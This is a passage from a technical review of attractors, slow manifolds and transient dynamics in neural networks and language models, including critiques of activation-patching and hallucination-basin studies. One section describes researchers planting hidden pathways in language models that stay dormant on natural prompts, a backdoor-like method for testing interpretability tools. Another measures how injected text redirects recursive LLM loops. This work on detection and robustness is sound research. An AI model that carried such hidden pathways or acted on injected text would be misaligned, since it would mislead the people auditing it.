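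This calculation uses a vector of length 0.45. The original test patches the subspace that the vector spans, which means rescaling the vector to length 1, and the output is then 5. A footnote in the reply says that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but the algebra shows that it makes it smaller. The toy network is still a poor setting for the test, because its output is a single number that depends on only one direction. Any patch along that direction succeeds, so the illusory direction passes too. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the axes of this network would make the illusory direction the genuine one.

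The reply's objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues often see rates around 85% in their own work, so they interpret this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share the task, so a component that moves the model's preference by half is significant even if it seldom changes the answer. For a second task, recalling facts, they trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may simply return the other fact's answer and is unlikely to generalise.

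### Why distance from natural states is a poor alarm

Rejecting patches that land too far from the states the network visits can exclude a genuine patch and keep an illusory one. In the three-unit network, the natural states lie on the line (x, 0, x). The genuine patch ends at (1, 0, 5), 2.83 from that line, while the illusory patch ends at (3, 2, 1), only 2.45 from it.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting hidden pathways in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every natural prompt in the benchmark, so the models behaved as before. Switching the pathways off after a successful patch showed whether the success had depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the distance to the nearest natural state scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at identifying the successes that depended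 on the pathways, where chance is 0.5. These successes therefore tended to lie closer to natural states than the genuine ones.

Liu and Chen got better results from a test of downstream activity. They reran each patched pass while clamping every later MLP unit to its normal range for the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual units out of their usual range. When every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

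They also found that optimisation tends to lead to such pathways. On the pronoun task, when DAS could use the more visible kinds of planted pathway, 81–100% of its successes relied on them. Any method that searches for an effective push, including one that looks for the shortest push across a basin boundary, could have the same weakness.

In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful patches with standard methods depended heavily on units outside their natural range. DAS in Qwen2.5-7B was a possible exception when the researchers barred it from the main direction of natural variation and from the direction it would normally find. On subject–verb agreement, 49 of its 154 successes looked suspicious. These results suggest that hidden pathways that push units out of range are rare in ordinary patching. They provide little evidence about hidden pathways that keep every unit in range, because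 when Liu and Chen planted pathways of that kind, the same check caught at most 2.6% of the successes that relied on them.

### Plateaus without attractors

A network whose output barely changes after a perturbation can be just as misleading. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) reports regions of the residual stream where small changes barely affect a transformer's output, with high sensitivity at the boundaries. The regions became more sharply defined with training and model size, and similar prompts tended to fall in the same region. *Activation plateaus*, a 2025 post, describes the effect by moving gradually from one input's activation to another's. The output hardly changes for most of the way, except for a sudden change somewhere in the middle.

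A function with only one attractor can produce two flat regions separated by a sharp boundary, which look like two basins of attraction. For example, as h moves from −10 to 10, tanh(h) stays within 0.04 of −1 for the first 40% of the way, rises steeply over the next 20%, and then stays within 0.04 of 1. But if the function is applied repeatedly, as h_t = tanh(h_{t−1}), values from both ends converge to 0, which is the only attractor and the steepest point of the curve.

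An attractor requires the state to return after a perturbation and stay there. An output that barely changes doesn't show that the state did either. A threshold in the readout can hide a displacement that never decays. *Interim research report*, from Apollo Research, comes closer to testing for a return. It describes perturbing GPT-2 small at an early layer and measuring the effect on the output or on the activations of a late layer. If the late activations with and without the perturbation differ by much less than the original perturbation, the layers in between have corrected some of the error. But each layer applies a different rule once, and then the pass ends, so this correction doesn't show that the state would stay where it is.

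The proposed explanation for plateaus is that models need to suppress the interference caused by packing many features into the same dimensions. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that artificial activations built from SAE features lacked the plateaus that surround real ones. A researcher who places a network in an artificial state and tests its stability may therefore find it more fragile than it is in normal operation.

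Plateaus also make null results weaker evidence that a direction is unimportant. A small perturbation may have no effect because it stays inside a plateau, even if a larger one in the same direction would cross the boundary and have a large effect.

### Hallucination as a basin

A *hallucination* is a fluent but false statement by a language model. Akarlar (2026) proposes in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* that hallucinated answers form an attractor basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave. He sampled 20 completions for each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 28-layer model. For 27 of the prompts, at least two completions were correct and at least two were hallucinated.

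He then patched activations between correct and hallucinated runs of the same prompt, in both directions and one layer at a time. He applied each patch at step 1, after the model had written its first token, and ran 24 trials per layer and direction, three on each of eight prompts. Putting a hallucinated activation into a correct run produced a hallucination in up to 87.5% of trials (layer 20), while the reverse patch produced a correct answer in at most 33.3% (layer 24). Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5% and 16.0%.

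Both peaks are the best of 28 layers, and Akarlar calls them exploratory because he did not correct for choosing the best layer. If every layer had the same true rate, equal to the observed average, and all trials were independent, the best layer would reach 33.3% correction more than half the time. The same is true of 87.5% corruption. The rates also varied when the same condition was repeated. A single patch at layer 20 and step 1 corrected 20.8%, 29.2% and 12.5% of runs in three sweeps, and it corrupted 87.5% in one sweep and 58.3% in another.

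This noise affects the claim that escape from the basin needs sustained intervention. The evidence for that claim is a rise in correction at layer 20 from 12.5% with one patched step to 33.3% with four, but one step reached 29.2% in another sweep.

The evidence from the controls is also weaker than it first appears. The best matched patches corrected more runs than rerunning the prompts did, which produced correct answers 10.4% of the time (p = 0.025). Their advantage over patches with activations from a different prompt, which corrected 12.5% of runs, had p = 0.056. In the full layer sweep, patching layer 20 corrected 5 of 24 runs, compared with a baseline of 5 of 48 (p ≈ 0.28).

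The text itself, rather than a hidden basin, may carry the commitment. Without a patch, a transformer's activations depend only on the text so far, so two runs of one prompt can't differ until they contain different tokens. Akarlar found no difference in the predictions before the first token and usually a large one immediately after it, as this account predicts. One prompt asks for the capital of Myanmar. If the model has already written "Yangon", patching in a correct activation at one layer doesn't remove the wrong name from the text, and the model reads it again at every later step. Akarlar acknowledges that the first divergent token changes all later input. Researchers could distinguish the two accounts by replacing that token without patching anything, and by patching activations while holding the text fixed.

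The text account explains why correction is hard, but by the same reasoning correct tokens should also protect correct runs. The asymmetry may instead arise because hallucination is more common even without patching. Over the 27 prompts, the unpatched completions were 32% correct, 55% hallucinated and 13% neither. Among the eight prompts with the lowest correct rates, about 16% were correct and at least 74% were hallucinated. The 10.4% baseline suggests that the patched prompts were also near this low end. If a patch merely disrupted the run and the model then produced one of its usual completions, corruption would appear frequent and correction rare, as they did.

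Testing this requires a control for corruption, which the study lacks. Its existing controls (patches from other prompts, patches between two hallucinated runs, and unpatched reruns) all measure how often the answer becomes correct. Akarlar compares the lowest corruption rate of any layer, 54.2%, with the baseline rate of correct answers and calls it five times higher. The corruption rate should instead be compared with how often correct runs end in hallucination when they continue from the same first token, either without a patch or with an activation from another correct run. Until someone measures those rates, the asymmetry is weak evidence for a basin.

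Akarlar also predicted each prompt's hallucination rate from its activations before the model generated any tokens, with a correlation of 0.776. Within individual prompt categories, such as invented entities or false premises, the correlation was not significant. The activations therefore seem to encode mainly the type of prompt, which they could do without a basin.

### How much text moves a recursive loop?

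Some systems repeatedly feed a model's output back to it as text, and these loops often settle into recognisable patterns. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, measured how much injected text it takes to move a settled loop, mostly with gpt-4o-mini. Each run lasted 30 steps. He inserted between 5 and 400 tokens at a chosen step, then compared the end of the run with the end of a paired run from the same prompt without the injection. Clustering sorted the final texts into a handful of end states. The *raw switching* rate is the share of pairs that ended in different states.

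In loops that appended each new output to a growing transcript, injecting about 40 tokens of text written to fit the conversation produced a raw switching rate of 50%, and the rate levelled off near 67% with larger injections. But two runs with no injection ended in different states about 35% of the time, because the model samples its words at random. Subtracting this stochastic floor leaves a net effect of about 15 percentage points at 40 tokens and at most about 32 points at any dose up to 400 tokens.

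The net effect can understate how many runs the injection redirected, because some of those runs would have differed from their partners anyway. If the injection always makes a share f of runs switch, and the rest switch at the floor rate of 35%, then the raw switching rate is f + 0.35(1 − f). A raw rate of 67% then implies that f is about 49%.

Kaplanski also measured persistence, because a switch by the end of a run does not show that the injection moved the loop and kept it there. In his main setup, the loop retained only the last 12,000 characters of text, so the injection was usually gone before the final measurement. At 400 tokens, about 36% of runs had left their original cluster after the injection and were still outside it at the end, but only about 16% were still in the cluster they had entered at the injection. With the full history available, the share of runs that left their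 original cluster and were still outside it at the end passed 50% near 400 tokens and reached 75–80% by 1,500.

In the full-history loop, however, the perturbation effectively continues because the injected text stays in the model's input at every step. The result is useful for judging how a deployed system would respond to malicious text, but as a test for an attractor, it is closer to the steady-input case described earlier. The loop that discards old text better tests whether a changed pattern sustains itself.

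The update rule can itself produce the result. If each new text replaces the old one, injecting a text by overwriting sets the next state directly. Raw switching was nearly total under this rule. When the injected text was in the model's input for one step but did not become the next state, switching fell to between 12% and 32%.

### Controls for the push itself

Pushing the activations the same distance in a random direction shows whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. The choice of random direction matters because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim re-examined the errors that sparse autoencoders make when they reconstruct activations. These errors had seemed to have an abnormally large effect on the model's predictions, but the effect no longer looked abnormal with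 an improved baseline for the perturbation directions. The experimenter should therefore match random pushes to the natural spread of activations as well as to the length of the test push, and apply them to runs of both outcomes.

Experiments that patch in natural states should test a complete recorded activation before a subspace. If patching the subspace produces the effect and patching the complete activation does not, as in the GPT-2 MLP, the subspace result needs a separate explanation. Even a complete activation may not fit its new context, since a vector recorded in one sentence may never occur alongside the activations at other positions in the sentence it is patched into. Patching between two runs with the same outcome helps measure the damage from this mismatch.

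The researcher should start reruns without intervention at the point where the push would have occurred, with the same text already in place, and count every outcome. Restarting from the prompt lets the model choose a new first token, so those reruns don't measure what would happen from that point without the push. Replacing an activation with its own value from the same run is also worthwhile, because any change beyond normal sampling variation would reveal a fault in the procedure.

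An effect counts as persistent only if it lasts after the perturbation has ended and no copy of the perturbation remains in the input. For a language model, this means feeding the unperturbed run's tokens to both runs, as in the earlier displacement protocol, and checking whether their predictions still differ several tokens later. In a recursive loop, researchers should measure the effect after the injected text has left the model's context and compare the result with unperturbed loops of the same length.

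## When is a slow manifold as good as an attractor?

On an ideal continuous attractor, the state never moves by itself. Trained networks rarely contain one, because almost any small change to the weights destroys it. A slow manifold usually remains, and it can store the same variable for a limited time. Whether that is good enough depends on how fast the state drifts and how long the task lasts.

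### A 1% error in the weights

The two-unit line attractor keeps any difference between its activities because each unit inhibits the other with a weight of exactly −1. Suppose both weights are −0.99 instead. While both units are active, their difference d = x₁ − x₂ and their sum s = x₁ + x₂ follow

ḋ = −0.01d, ṡ = 2 − 1.99s

The sum still settles quickly, now at 1.005 instead of 1, but the difference decays. A stored difference of 0.4 falls to 0.36 by t = 10 and to 0.02 by t = 300. The network now has only one fixed point, in the middle of the old line, where the two activities are equal.

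With weights of −1.01, the difference grows at the same rate instead. The middle of the line becomes a saddle, and the two ends, (1, 0) and (0, 1), become stable. A stored value of 0.4 rises to 0.44 by t = 10 and gets close to 1 after about 90 time units. Any positive value ends up at 1 and any negative value at −1, so the network eventually retains only the sign.

Mathematicians call a system *structurally unstable* if arbitrarily small changes to its update rule can alter its qualitative behaviour, such as the number of its fixed points. Ságodi and colleagues showed that when all four recurrent weights change slightly at random, the line attractor is replaced by a single stable fixed point with probability 3/4, or by two stable points with an unstable one between them with probability 1/4. Changes to the weights preserve the full line only if they balance exactly, and random changes have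 zero probability of doing so. Synapses in a brain keep changing through learning and spontaneous fluctuations, so neuroscientists have long worried that continuous attractors need implausibly fine tuning.

The outputs differ less at t = 10. From a stored value of 0.4, the three networks give 0.36, 0.40 and 0.44. The two altered networks behave in opposite ways in the long term, but for a short time both work almost as well as the original.

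### What survives the change

In both altered networks, the state still returns quickly to a line close to the old one and then drifts along it. Ságodi and colleagues explain this behavior with Fenichel's *persistent manifold theorem* from the 1970s, which applies to a connected and bounded continuous attractor in a sufficiently smooth system. If the change to the dynamics is small enough, a manifold of the same shape remains close by. Trajectories that start on this manifold can leave it only through its edges, and nearby states still return to it. The manifold's displacement and the speed of the drift along it are at most roughly proportional to the size of the change.

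The attractor must also be *normally hyperbolic*. At every point on it, displacements off the manifold must shrink at no less than some fixed positive rate, while displacements along it neither shrink nor grow. For a slow manifold, Ságodi and colleagues allow drift along the manifold as long as the return towards it is uniformly faster. The network with weights of −0.99 easily meets this condition, since its eigenvalues of −1.99 and −0.01 give time constants of about 0.5 for the return and 100 for the drift.

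The theorem applies only to changes whose values and first derivatives are both small. The two-unit network isn't smooth where a unit switches off, so applying the theorem to it also requires that the line attract states from everywhere, which it does. Marraffa and colleagues used the same theory for the context-dependent decision network described earlier. Their argument that the slow manifold persists as the input varies requires that the fixed points anchoring it remain hyperbolic.

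On a ring, the theorem leaves few possible outcomes. Either the state drifts in the same direction all the way round, making the ring a limit cycle, or the drift changes direction an even number of times, which normally gives alternating stable points and saddles. Ságodi and colleagues randomly altered the weights of a six-neuron model of the fly's heading circuit and found between 2 and 12 fixed points on the ring. Over a range of perturbation sizes, the number depended on the direction of the change in weights, not its size. Other well-known ring models have isolated fixed points even with unaltered weights, because their rings are exact only with infinitely many neurons.

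Fixed points in the right places do not guarantee a fast return. Ságodi and colleagues also built 10-unit networks with a method that places fixed points on a ring and sets the eigenvalues there. After a push of length 0.01 within the plane of the ring, the state flowed back to the ring, but after a push a thousand times smaller out of that plane, it typically moved away. A plot of the flow within the plane would have looked like that of a sound attractor, so a test of normal hyperbolicity also needs pushes out of the plane.

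### How much memory the drift costs

The theorem makes it possible to limit the error without knowing where the fixed points are. If v is the highest drift speed anywhere on the manifold, no state can travel further than vt in time t, and therefore

average memory error at time t ≤ t · v

The error is averaged over all starting states. In the network with weights of −0.99, the output drifts fastest at the ends of the line, at a speed of 0.01. By t = 10 the bound is 0.1, and if the stored values are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the true average error is about 0.05. By t = 300 the bound is 3, which is uninformative because it exceeds the whole range of outputs.

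Ságodi and colleagues also prove a converse. If a slow manifold is bounded, attracting and normally hyperbolic, subtracting the drift at every point turns it into a true continuous attractor. This requires a change no larger than v, so they use v to measure how far a system is from a continuous attractor. But the proof changes the equations directly, so it doesn't guarantee that any network weights would produce the same attractor.

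How much error a given v allows depends on the duration. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) reports maximum drifts of about 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ for networks that had to remember a target for an eye movement, and describes these values as exceptionally low. If those speeds are per time unit, the bound after 400 units is 0.4 at the higher speed and 0.04 at the lower one. On a ring of radius 1, an error of 0.4 (about 23°) would be serious, while 0.04 (about 2°) would be minor.

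The bound also leaves out noise. Suppose noise moves the output in random steps with a standard deviation of 0.01 per time unit. After 10 units, the output of a perfect line attractor would typically be off by about 0.03, because nothing corrects errors along the line. The drift from 0.4 to 0.36 is about the same size, so removing it would improve the memory only modestly over that period.

### Networks that agree until the trial ends

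To test whether training produces such manifolds, Ságodi and colleagues trained plain RNNs with three different activation functions and two gated RNNs, the LSTM and the GRU. They trained 10 networks of each kind at hidden sizes of 64, 128 and 256, with noise in the state. In one task, the network received an angular velocity for 256 steps and had to report the total angle turned. In the other, it had to remember a target on a circle through a delay of 50 to 400 steps within a 512-step trial.

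All the solutions they describe had a slow manifold suited to storing an angle. The most common was a ring of alternating stable points and saddles, and the number of points varied widely between networks. A rarer solution was a slow torus, on which the state kept circling while the remembered angle hardly changed. LSTMs and GRUs also formed slow rings. Networks that had to track two angles formed a torus with one direction for each angle.

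These results cover only networks that learned the task, with a normalised error below 1%. For some of the networks that failed, the method did not capture a meaningful manifold. Training with noise also favours solutions in which the state returns after a small push. The experiments are therefore good evidence about successful, noise-trained networks but weaker evidence about networks trained in other ways.

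On the angular velocity task, the average error at 256 steps stayed within the bound. After that, the errors of networks that had performed similarly grew apart, because the long-run error depends on where the fixed points are. On average, the long-run error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points.

A simple ring shows how this can happen. Let a stored angle θ drift according to

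θ̇ = −v sin(nθ)

This ring has n evenly spaced stable angles, with a saddle halfway between each pair. With v = 0.0001 radians per step, rings with n = 4 and n = 16 both have an average error of 0.9° after 256 steps, within the bound of 1.5°, so performance on trials of that length could not distinguish them. In the long run, every angle moves to the nearest stable one, and the average error becomes 22.5° for n = 4 and 5.6° for n = 16.

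If the ring is a limit cycle, the error eventually reaches 180°, the largest possible. The information may still be there, since without noise a readout that knew the elapsed time could correct for the rotation. The readouts in these experiments were fixed and linear, so they could not make that correction. Stable points, however, lose information because angles that started far apart end up together. With 16 equal basins, the final state carries four bits about the original angle.

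### Four conditions

Ságodi and colleagues argue that a system for storing a continuous value must be close to a continuous attractor if it meets four conditions:

- Its activity corresponds smoothly, and approximately one to one, with the content of the memory.
- The content of the memory drifts no faster than some limit.
- The memory survives noise in the state, such as a brief push to the activations.
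- The memory survives small changes to the dynamics, such as altered weights.

The first condition excludes a feedforward chain, which represents the same value with different activity as the signal travels along it. An off-manifold push tests the third condition. To test the fourth, researchers alter the weights slightly and measure the drift again. This experiment is less common, but it is easy to run in an artificial network, and it distinguishes a robust slow manifold from one that depends on finely tuned weights.

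The second condition concerns the content of the memory, not the whole state. Activity on the slow torus never stops moving, so a researcher measuring its total speed would conclude that the network had no stable memory. Ságodi and colleagues prove a more general result for this case, in which the dynamics separate into a slow part that carries the memory and another part that does not affect the output, however fast it moves.

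Meeting all four conditions doesn't make an attractor functional. The idle accumulator v from the first section could meet them even though nothing in its network reads the value it stores.

### How the search can mislead

Ságodi and colleagues located each slow manifold by running the network for 16 times the length of a trial and keeping the states where its speed was less than a thousandth of the trajectory's top speed. They warn that if the return to the manifold and the drift along it have similar speeds, such a threshold may select states that the network is only passing through. They saw no sign of this in their own networks and attribute its absence to the noise in training.

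A strict threshold can cause the opposite error. In the two-unit network with weights of −0.99, the state moves along the line at a speed of about 0.007|d|. If a trajectory's top speed is 1, the threshold keeps only the states with |d| below 0.14. The researcher would find only a short segment around the fixed point, even though the whole line works as a memory for 10 time units.

The right threshold also depends on its purpose. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) accepts a fixed point only if the squared step length is below 10⁻¹⁰, which suits a search for isolated fixed points. Applying that threshold to the speed in the two-unit example would accept only states with |d| below about 0.0014. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, in their work on phrases like "not bad", instead accepted any point whose step was much smaller than the linear term in the approximation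 around it. This is a sensible way to choose points for linearisation, but it does not show that a memory lasts, because small steps can still add up over a long review.

Counting fixed points can make equivalent networks look different. The network with weights of −0.99 has one fixed point and the network with −1.01 has three, but when both start from 0.4, their outputs differ by only 0.08 after 10 time units. Earlier comparisons of trained networks could align fixed points only if every network had the same number of them. Ságodi and colleagues avoid this restriction by comparing the manifolds and the drift along them. The count becomes informative when the task lasts long enough for the state to reach the fixed points.

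Letting the state relax for too long is a related mistake. In *Implementing Inductive Bias for Different Navigation Tasks Through Diverse RNN Attractors*, Xu and Barak (2020) trained RNNs to guide an agent around a square arena where it could sense only neighbouring cells. Before the agent learned to find rewards, they trained some networks to encode its position and others to encode the last wall it had met. They expected to find only approximate fixed points.

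Xu and Barak had no natural resting condition in which to look for these points, because their agent was always moving. They recorded network states along with the agent's position, then ran the network from each state for m more steps while feeding it the average of the four possible movements. To check whether the relaxed states were still relevant, they took states from new trajectories, found the 15 nearest relaxed states for each, and estimated the agent's position from the positions recorded with those 15. In a network trained to encode position, accuracy began to fall at around m = 25. Xu and Barak concluded that further relaxation led to irrelevant fixed points.

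A search that ran until the state stopped moving would thus have missed the structure that represented position. Crossing the 15-cell arena takes only 14 moves, and position decoding improved as the agent encountered more walls, so the network probably didn't need a position memory that lasted much longer. But the 25-step figure doesn't directly measure how long the memory lasts, because the agent never receives an average of four movements during the task.

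### Ghosts of vanished fixed points

Some slow regions contain no fixed point at all. The first section described a "ghost", where trajectories slow down near the place where two fixed points used to be. Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, give a precise definition. A ghost is a local minimum of speed at which the speed is above zero and all directions except the direction of motion are stable. Nearby states therefore funnel into a narrow channel and pass slowly through it. Up to a change of scale, the motion along the channel is approximately

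κ̇ = r + κ²

where κ is the position along the channel. If r is negative, there is a stable fixed point at −√(−r) and an unstable one at +√(−r). As r rises to zero the two merge, which is called a saddle-node bifurcation, and for positive r neither exists. A state that starts at κ = 0 then takes a time of about π/(2√r) to escape. For r = 0.0001 that is 157 time units, and making r a hundred times smaller makes the delay ten times longer.

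A ghost can therefore work as a timer. Dinc and colleagues trained this one-variable system to keep its output at 0 until a set time T and then switch to 1, which requires r to shrink in proportion to 1/T². In RNNs with low-rank connectivity, ghosts appeared before sudden improvements in performance during training. They also found the mechanism in RNNs without that restriction, trained on standard working-memory tasks. A network can succeed on tasks like these without ever forming an attractor, as long as the delay is long enough.

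Pushes along the channel distinguish a ghost from a stable fixed point. With r = 0.0001, a push from κ = 0 to 0.05 cuts the remaining delay from 157 time units to 20, while a push to −0.05 extends it to 294. A stable fixed point would draw the state back after a small enough push in either direction. The difference can be hard to see in a short recording, and it can disappear after a tiny change in the network. If r falls from 0.0001 to −0.0001, a state that starts at 0 settles at −0.01 and stays there.

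A ghost's influence fades as the system moves further from the bifurcation (*Ghost states underlying spatial and temporal patterns*, 2024). *Ghost channels and ghost cycles guiding long transients in dynamical systems* (2023) describes slow flows from one ghost to the next and argues that they capture long transients in noisy systems better than traditional saddle-based models. Koch (2026), in *Generalized saddle-node ghosts and their composite structures in dynamical systems*, extends the definition to ghosts with more than one slow direction and provides algorithms for finding them.

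The term "ghost" can cause confusion because Ságodi and colleagues also use it for the slow manifold left by a continuous attractor, although that manifold usually contains fixed points. The manifold can hold a range of values for a while, whereas a single ghost as Dinc and colleagues define it mainly delays a transition.

### Measuring drift against the task

To test a slow manifold, the researcher needs to know how long the network must hold a value and how much error the task allows. The researcher then starts the network from many stored values, gives it the input it normally receives during the delay, and measures how far the decoded value has drifted by the end. The largest drift matters as well as the average, because drift can be fast on one part of the manifold and almost absent elsewhere.

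Pushes off and along the manifold then show whether the network's own dynamics maintain it for that long. In the network with weights of −0.99, only 2% of an off-manifold push remains after 2 time units, while an on-manifold push keeps 98% of its size after 2 units and 90% after 10. This network is as good as a line attractor for a task that lasts 10 units and tolerates a 10% loss, but not for one that lasts 300 units, because only 5% of the on-manifold push would remain by then.

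The measurement without a push is necessary even if the pushes give ideal results. Suppose the state moves round a ring at a constant 0.01 radians per time unit. Two runs that start at different angles stay the same angle apart, so the effect of an on-manifold push never fades. But after 100 time units, a fixed readout would be wrong by 57° in both runs.

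## What if the computation happens before the state settles?

A slow manifold can hold a value for long enough even though it isn't an attractor. Conversely, a network can have a true attractor and reach it on every trial, but only after finishing its task. The ghosts in the last section, which delay a switch until the right moment, work similarly. The part of a trajectory before the state settles is the *transient*. If later computation reads the state only during the transient, the fixed point at the end exists but isn't used.

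### A push that grows before it fades

Two units are enough to build such a network:

a_t = 0.5a_{t−1}, b_t = 0.5b_{t−1} + 4a_{t−1}

Suppose the input sets a to 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and b starts at 0. After a "yes", b is 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1.25 over the next five steps, and it falls to 0.08 by step 10. After a "no", b takes the same values with the opposite sign. A readout of b separates the two answers by 8 at step 2 but by only 0.16 at step 10, a difference that modest noise would hide.

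The only fixed point is (0, 0), and it attracts states from every direction. It would pass any test of stability, but it doesn't encode the answer, because both inputs lead to it. Setting a to 0 before the first step destroys the answer, but doing so just after step 2 changes nothing that the readout uses.

Both eigenvalues are 0.5. A push to b alone halves at each step, but a push to a feeds b for several steps before both fade. This effect, called *non-normal amplification*, can occur when the matrix of the update rule lacks a full set of orthogonal eigenvectors. The feedforward chain that Qian and colleagues simulated also has one-way connections and holds its memory in the same way.

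Park, Ságodi and Sokół (2023) classify such networks as *fading memory* systems in *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors*. These systems store information in transient activity that eventually returns to a single stable state. This return limits how long the information lasts, and amplification extends that time only slightly. If the connection from a to b were ten times stronger, b would first fall below 0.08 at step 14 instead of step 10.

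### Odours in the locust

The classic biological case is the locust's antennal lobe, which receives signals from the smell receptors. Its projection neurons send their output to Kenyon cells in a region called the mushroom body. *Transient dynamics versus fixed points in odor representations* (Mazor and Laurent, 2005) described the steady part of the projection neurons' response to a long odour as a fixed point and compared it with the transients before and after it.

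*A spatiotemporal coding mechanism for background invariant odor recognition* summarises findings on this system. Activity changes fastest just after an odour starts and just after it stops. If the odour continues, activity converges to a steady state within about 1.5 seconds. Activity differs most between odours during the two transients, which also drive most of the spiking in downstream neurons. *Asymmetric and transient properties of reciprocal activity of antagonists*, a study of cat movements that reviews the same work, gives a settling time of 2–3 seconds and adds that activity becomes less specific to the odour once it is stable.

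The steady state therefore appears to contribute little to identifying the odour. It also lasts only as long as the odour does, so it is a fixed point maintained by the input. Its stability would be a poor guide to where the useful information is. When researchers presented two odours in quick succession, the projection neurons sometimes reached states that matched neither odour alone nor a steady mixture of the two, and a catalogue of steady states would omit these.

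But this evidence comes from recordings, and an animal may not use a strong downstream response. Moths could not learn to associate an odour with a reward that arrived only after the neural response to the odour's end. Researchers could test the locust's steady state directly by silencing some projection neurons either during the onset transient or for an equally long period during the steady state, then comparing how well the animal recognises the odour. A simpler test would be to present odours for less than a second. If the locust recognised them just as well, it would not need the steady state.

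A downstream area can also respond before the upstream area has settled. In the honeybee, according to *Ensemble Response in Mushroom Body Output Neurons of the Honey Bee*, the output neurons respond faster than odour processing unfolds two synapses earlier. A circuit's settling time is therefore a poor estimate of when its information has been used.

### Sequences of states

Researchers disagree about what produces the locust's transients. Rabinovich and collaborators proposed that the transients follow *heteroclinic orbits*, paths that connect one saddle to the next. The state approaches a saddle along its stable directions, slows down, and leaves along an unstable direction toward another saddle. The sequence of saddles identifies the odour, although none of them is an attractor.

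*Modelling Odor Decoding in the Antennal Lobe* uses a version of this account in which the antennal lobe represents each odour by a few *metastable* states, where activity lingers before moving on. Projection neuron activity reportedly changes every 50–300 milliseconds, so the paper estimates that four or five such states could cover the onset of an odour. Part of its evidence is that simulated and recorded trajectories look similar when plotted on three principal components. But as the second section showed, smooth activity can produce curved trajectories in such plots without any saddles.

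*Transient dynamics between displaced fixed points* (Buckley and Nowotny, 2011) points out that an earlier attempt to build heteroclinic orbits from biologically realistic neurons needed non-standard assumptions about the synapses. In the paper's alternative, an odour moves the circuit's fixed point, and the transient is the path the state takes from the old fixed point to the new one.

Small pushes could help distinguish the two accounts. Near a saddle, a displacement ε along the unstable direction grows exponentially at rate λ, so it reaches a size of 1 after a time of ln(1/ε)/λ. If λ is 10 per second and ε is 0.01, the state leaves after 0.46 seconds. A push that raises ε to 0.1 cuts this to 0.23 seconds and makes the rest of the sequence happen earlier. If the state is instead moving towards a displaced fixed point that attracts it from all sides, the effect of the push fades and the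 state reaches the same place at nearly the same time.

### Memory in an oscillation

A network can store information indefinitely in a state that keeps moving, though not in a transient that fades. Park and colleagues propose using *periodic* attractors, which are closed loops, or *quasi-periodic* ones, which combine oscillations at unrelated frequencies so that the state never exactly repeats. A push along a closed loop has a lasting effect on the oscillation's timing, so the phase can store a continuous value.

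Their argument is based on learning. The derivative of the state at time t₁ with respect to the state at an earlier time t₀ measures how much a small push at t₀ changes the state at t₁. In gradient-based training, the same derivative carries the error signal back from t₁ to t₀. If the effect of small pushes fades over an interval, the error signal carried back across that interval fades too.

Two point attractors can hold one bit forever, but they carry learning signals poorly because small pushes within each basin die out, and so does the gradient. A continuous attractor preserves both the memory and the gradient, but almost any small change to the weights destroys it. Park and colleagues argue that periodic and quasi-periodic attractors survive such changes and still carry learning signals over arbitrarily long intervals. They conjecture, but do not prove, that no other structure does both.

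Although the oscillation survives a change in the weights, the value stored in its phase may not. Suppose the phase advances by 0.1 radians per step, and a readout subtracts 0.1 radians per step to recover the starting phase. If the altered weights make the oscillation 1% faster, the recovered value is off by 0.1 radians (about 6°) after 100 steps and by 1 radian (57°) after 1,000. A second oscillation that sped up by the same amount could serve as a reference, since the difference between the two phases would stay constant.

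A search for fixed points would miss this memory, as with the slow torus in the last section. Testing for it requires comparing a perturbed run with an otherwise identical unperturbed run and checking whether the phase difference between them lasts and changes the output as predicted.

### Fixed points that look like cycles

Unlike an ordinary transformer, a *looped language model* applies the same block of layers several times before it predicts the next token. Because the same update repeats, researchers can check whether the state reaches a fixed point before the loops end.

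*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) studied four looped models on 256 school-level maths problems. The researchers measured how far the state after each loop was from the state after the 128th. The distance shrank quickly in Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama that other researchers had converted to use loops, but the state kept drifting in the fourth model, Ouro.

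A state that has converged in this sense can still look as if it is moving. Suppose a block has two layers. The first turns x into 0.5x + 3, and the second subtracts 1. If x is 4 at the start of a loop, the first layer gives 5 and the second gives 4 again. The state is always 4 when measured once per loop, but it keeps alternating between 5 and 4 when measured after every layer.

Blayney and colleagues call this a *cyclic fixed point* and show that it follows from repeating the layers. If layers B₁ to B_k together map a state X to itself, applying B₁ to both sides shows that B₁(X) is a fixed point of the same loop started at layer 2. Each starting layer therefore has its own fixed point. A plot of the states after successive layers shows a closed path because the layers change the state in different ways, not because the state oscillates from one loop to the next.

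Oscillations between loops are rare. About 0.02% of tokens in Huginn failed to reach a fixed point with no system prompt, and 0.14% failed with a long prompt that gave the model a persona. These percentages depend on detection thresholds that Blayney and colleagues chose by eye, but such behaviour remained rare across other settings.

All three converging models receive the embedded text again at every loop, a design known as *input injection*. Because the question remains available from outside, convergence does not show that the models retain it, though the fixed point may contain the result of the computation. In untrained networks, most designs converged with input injection, and none did without it.

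The useful part of the computation may also end well before the last loop. Huginn was trained with about 32 loops, but a linear classifier applied to its state became much better at picking the right answer to science questions only over roughly the first 10, and then its accuracy levelled off.

### Tokens that settle at different times

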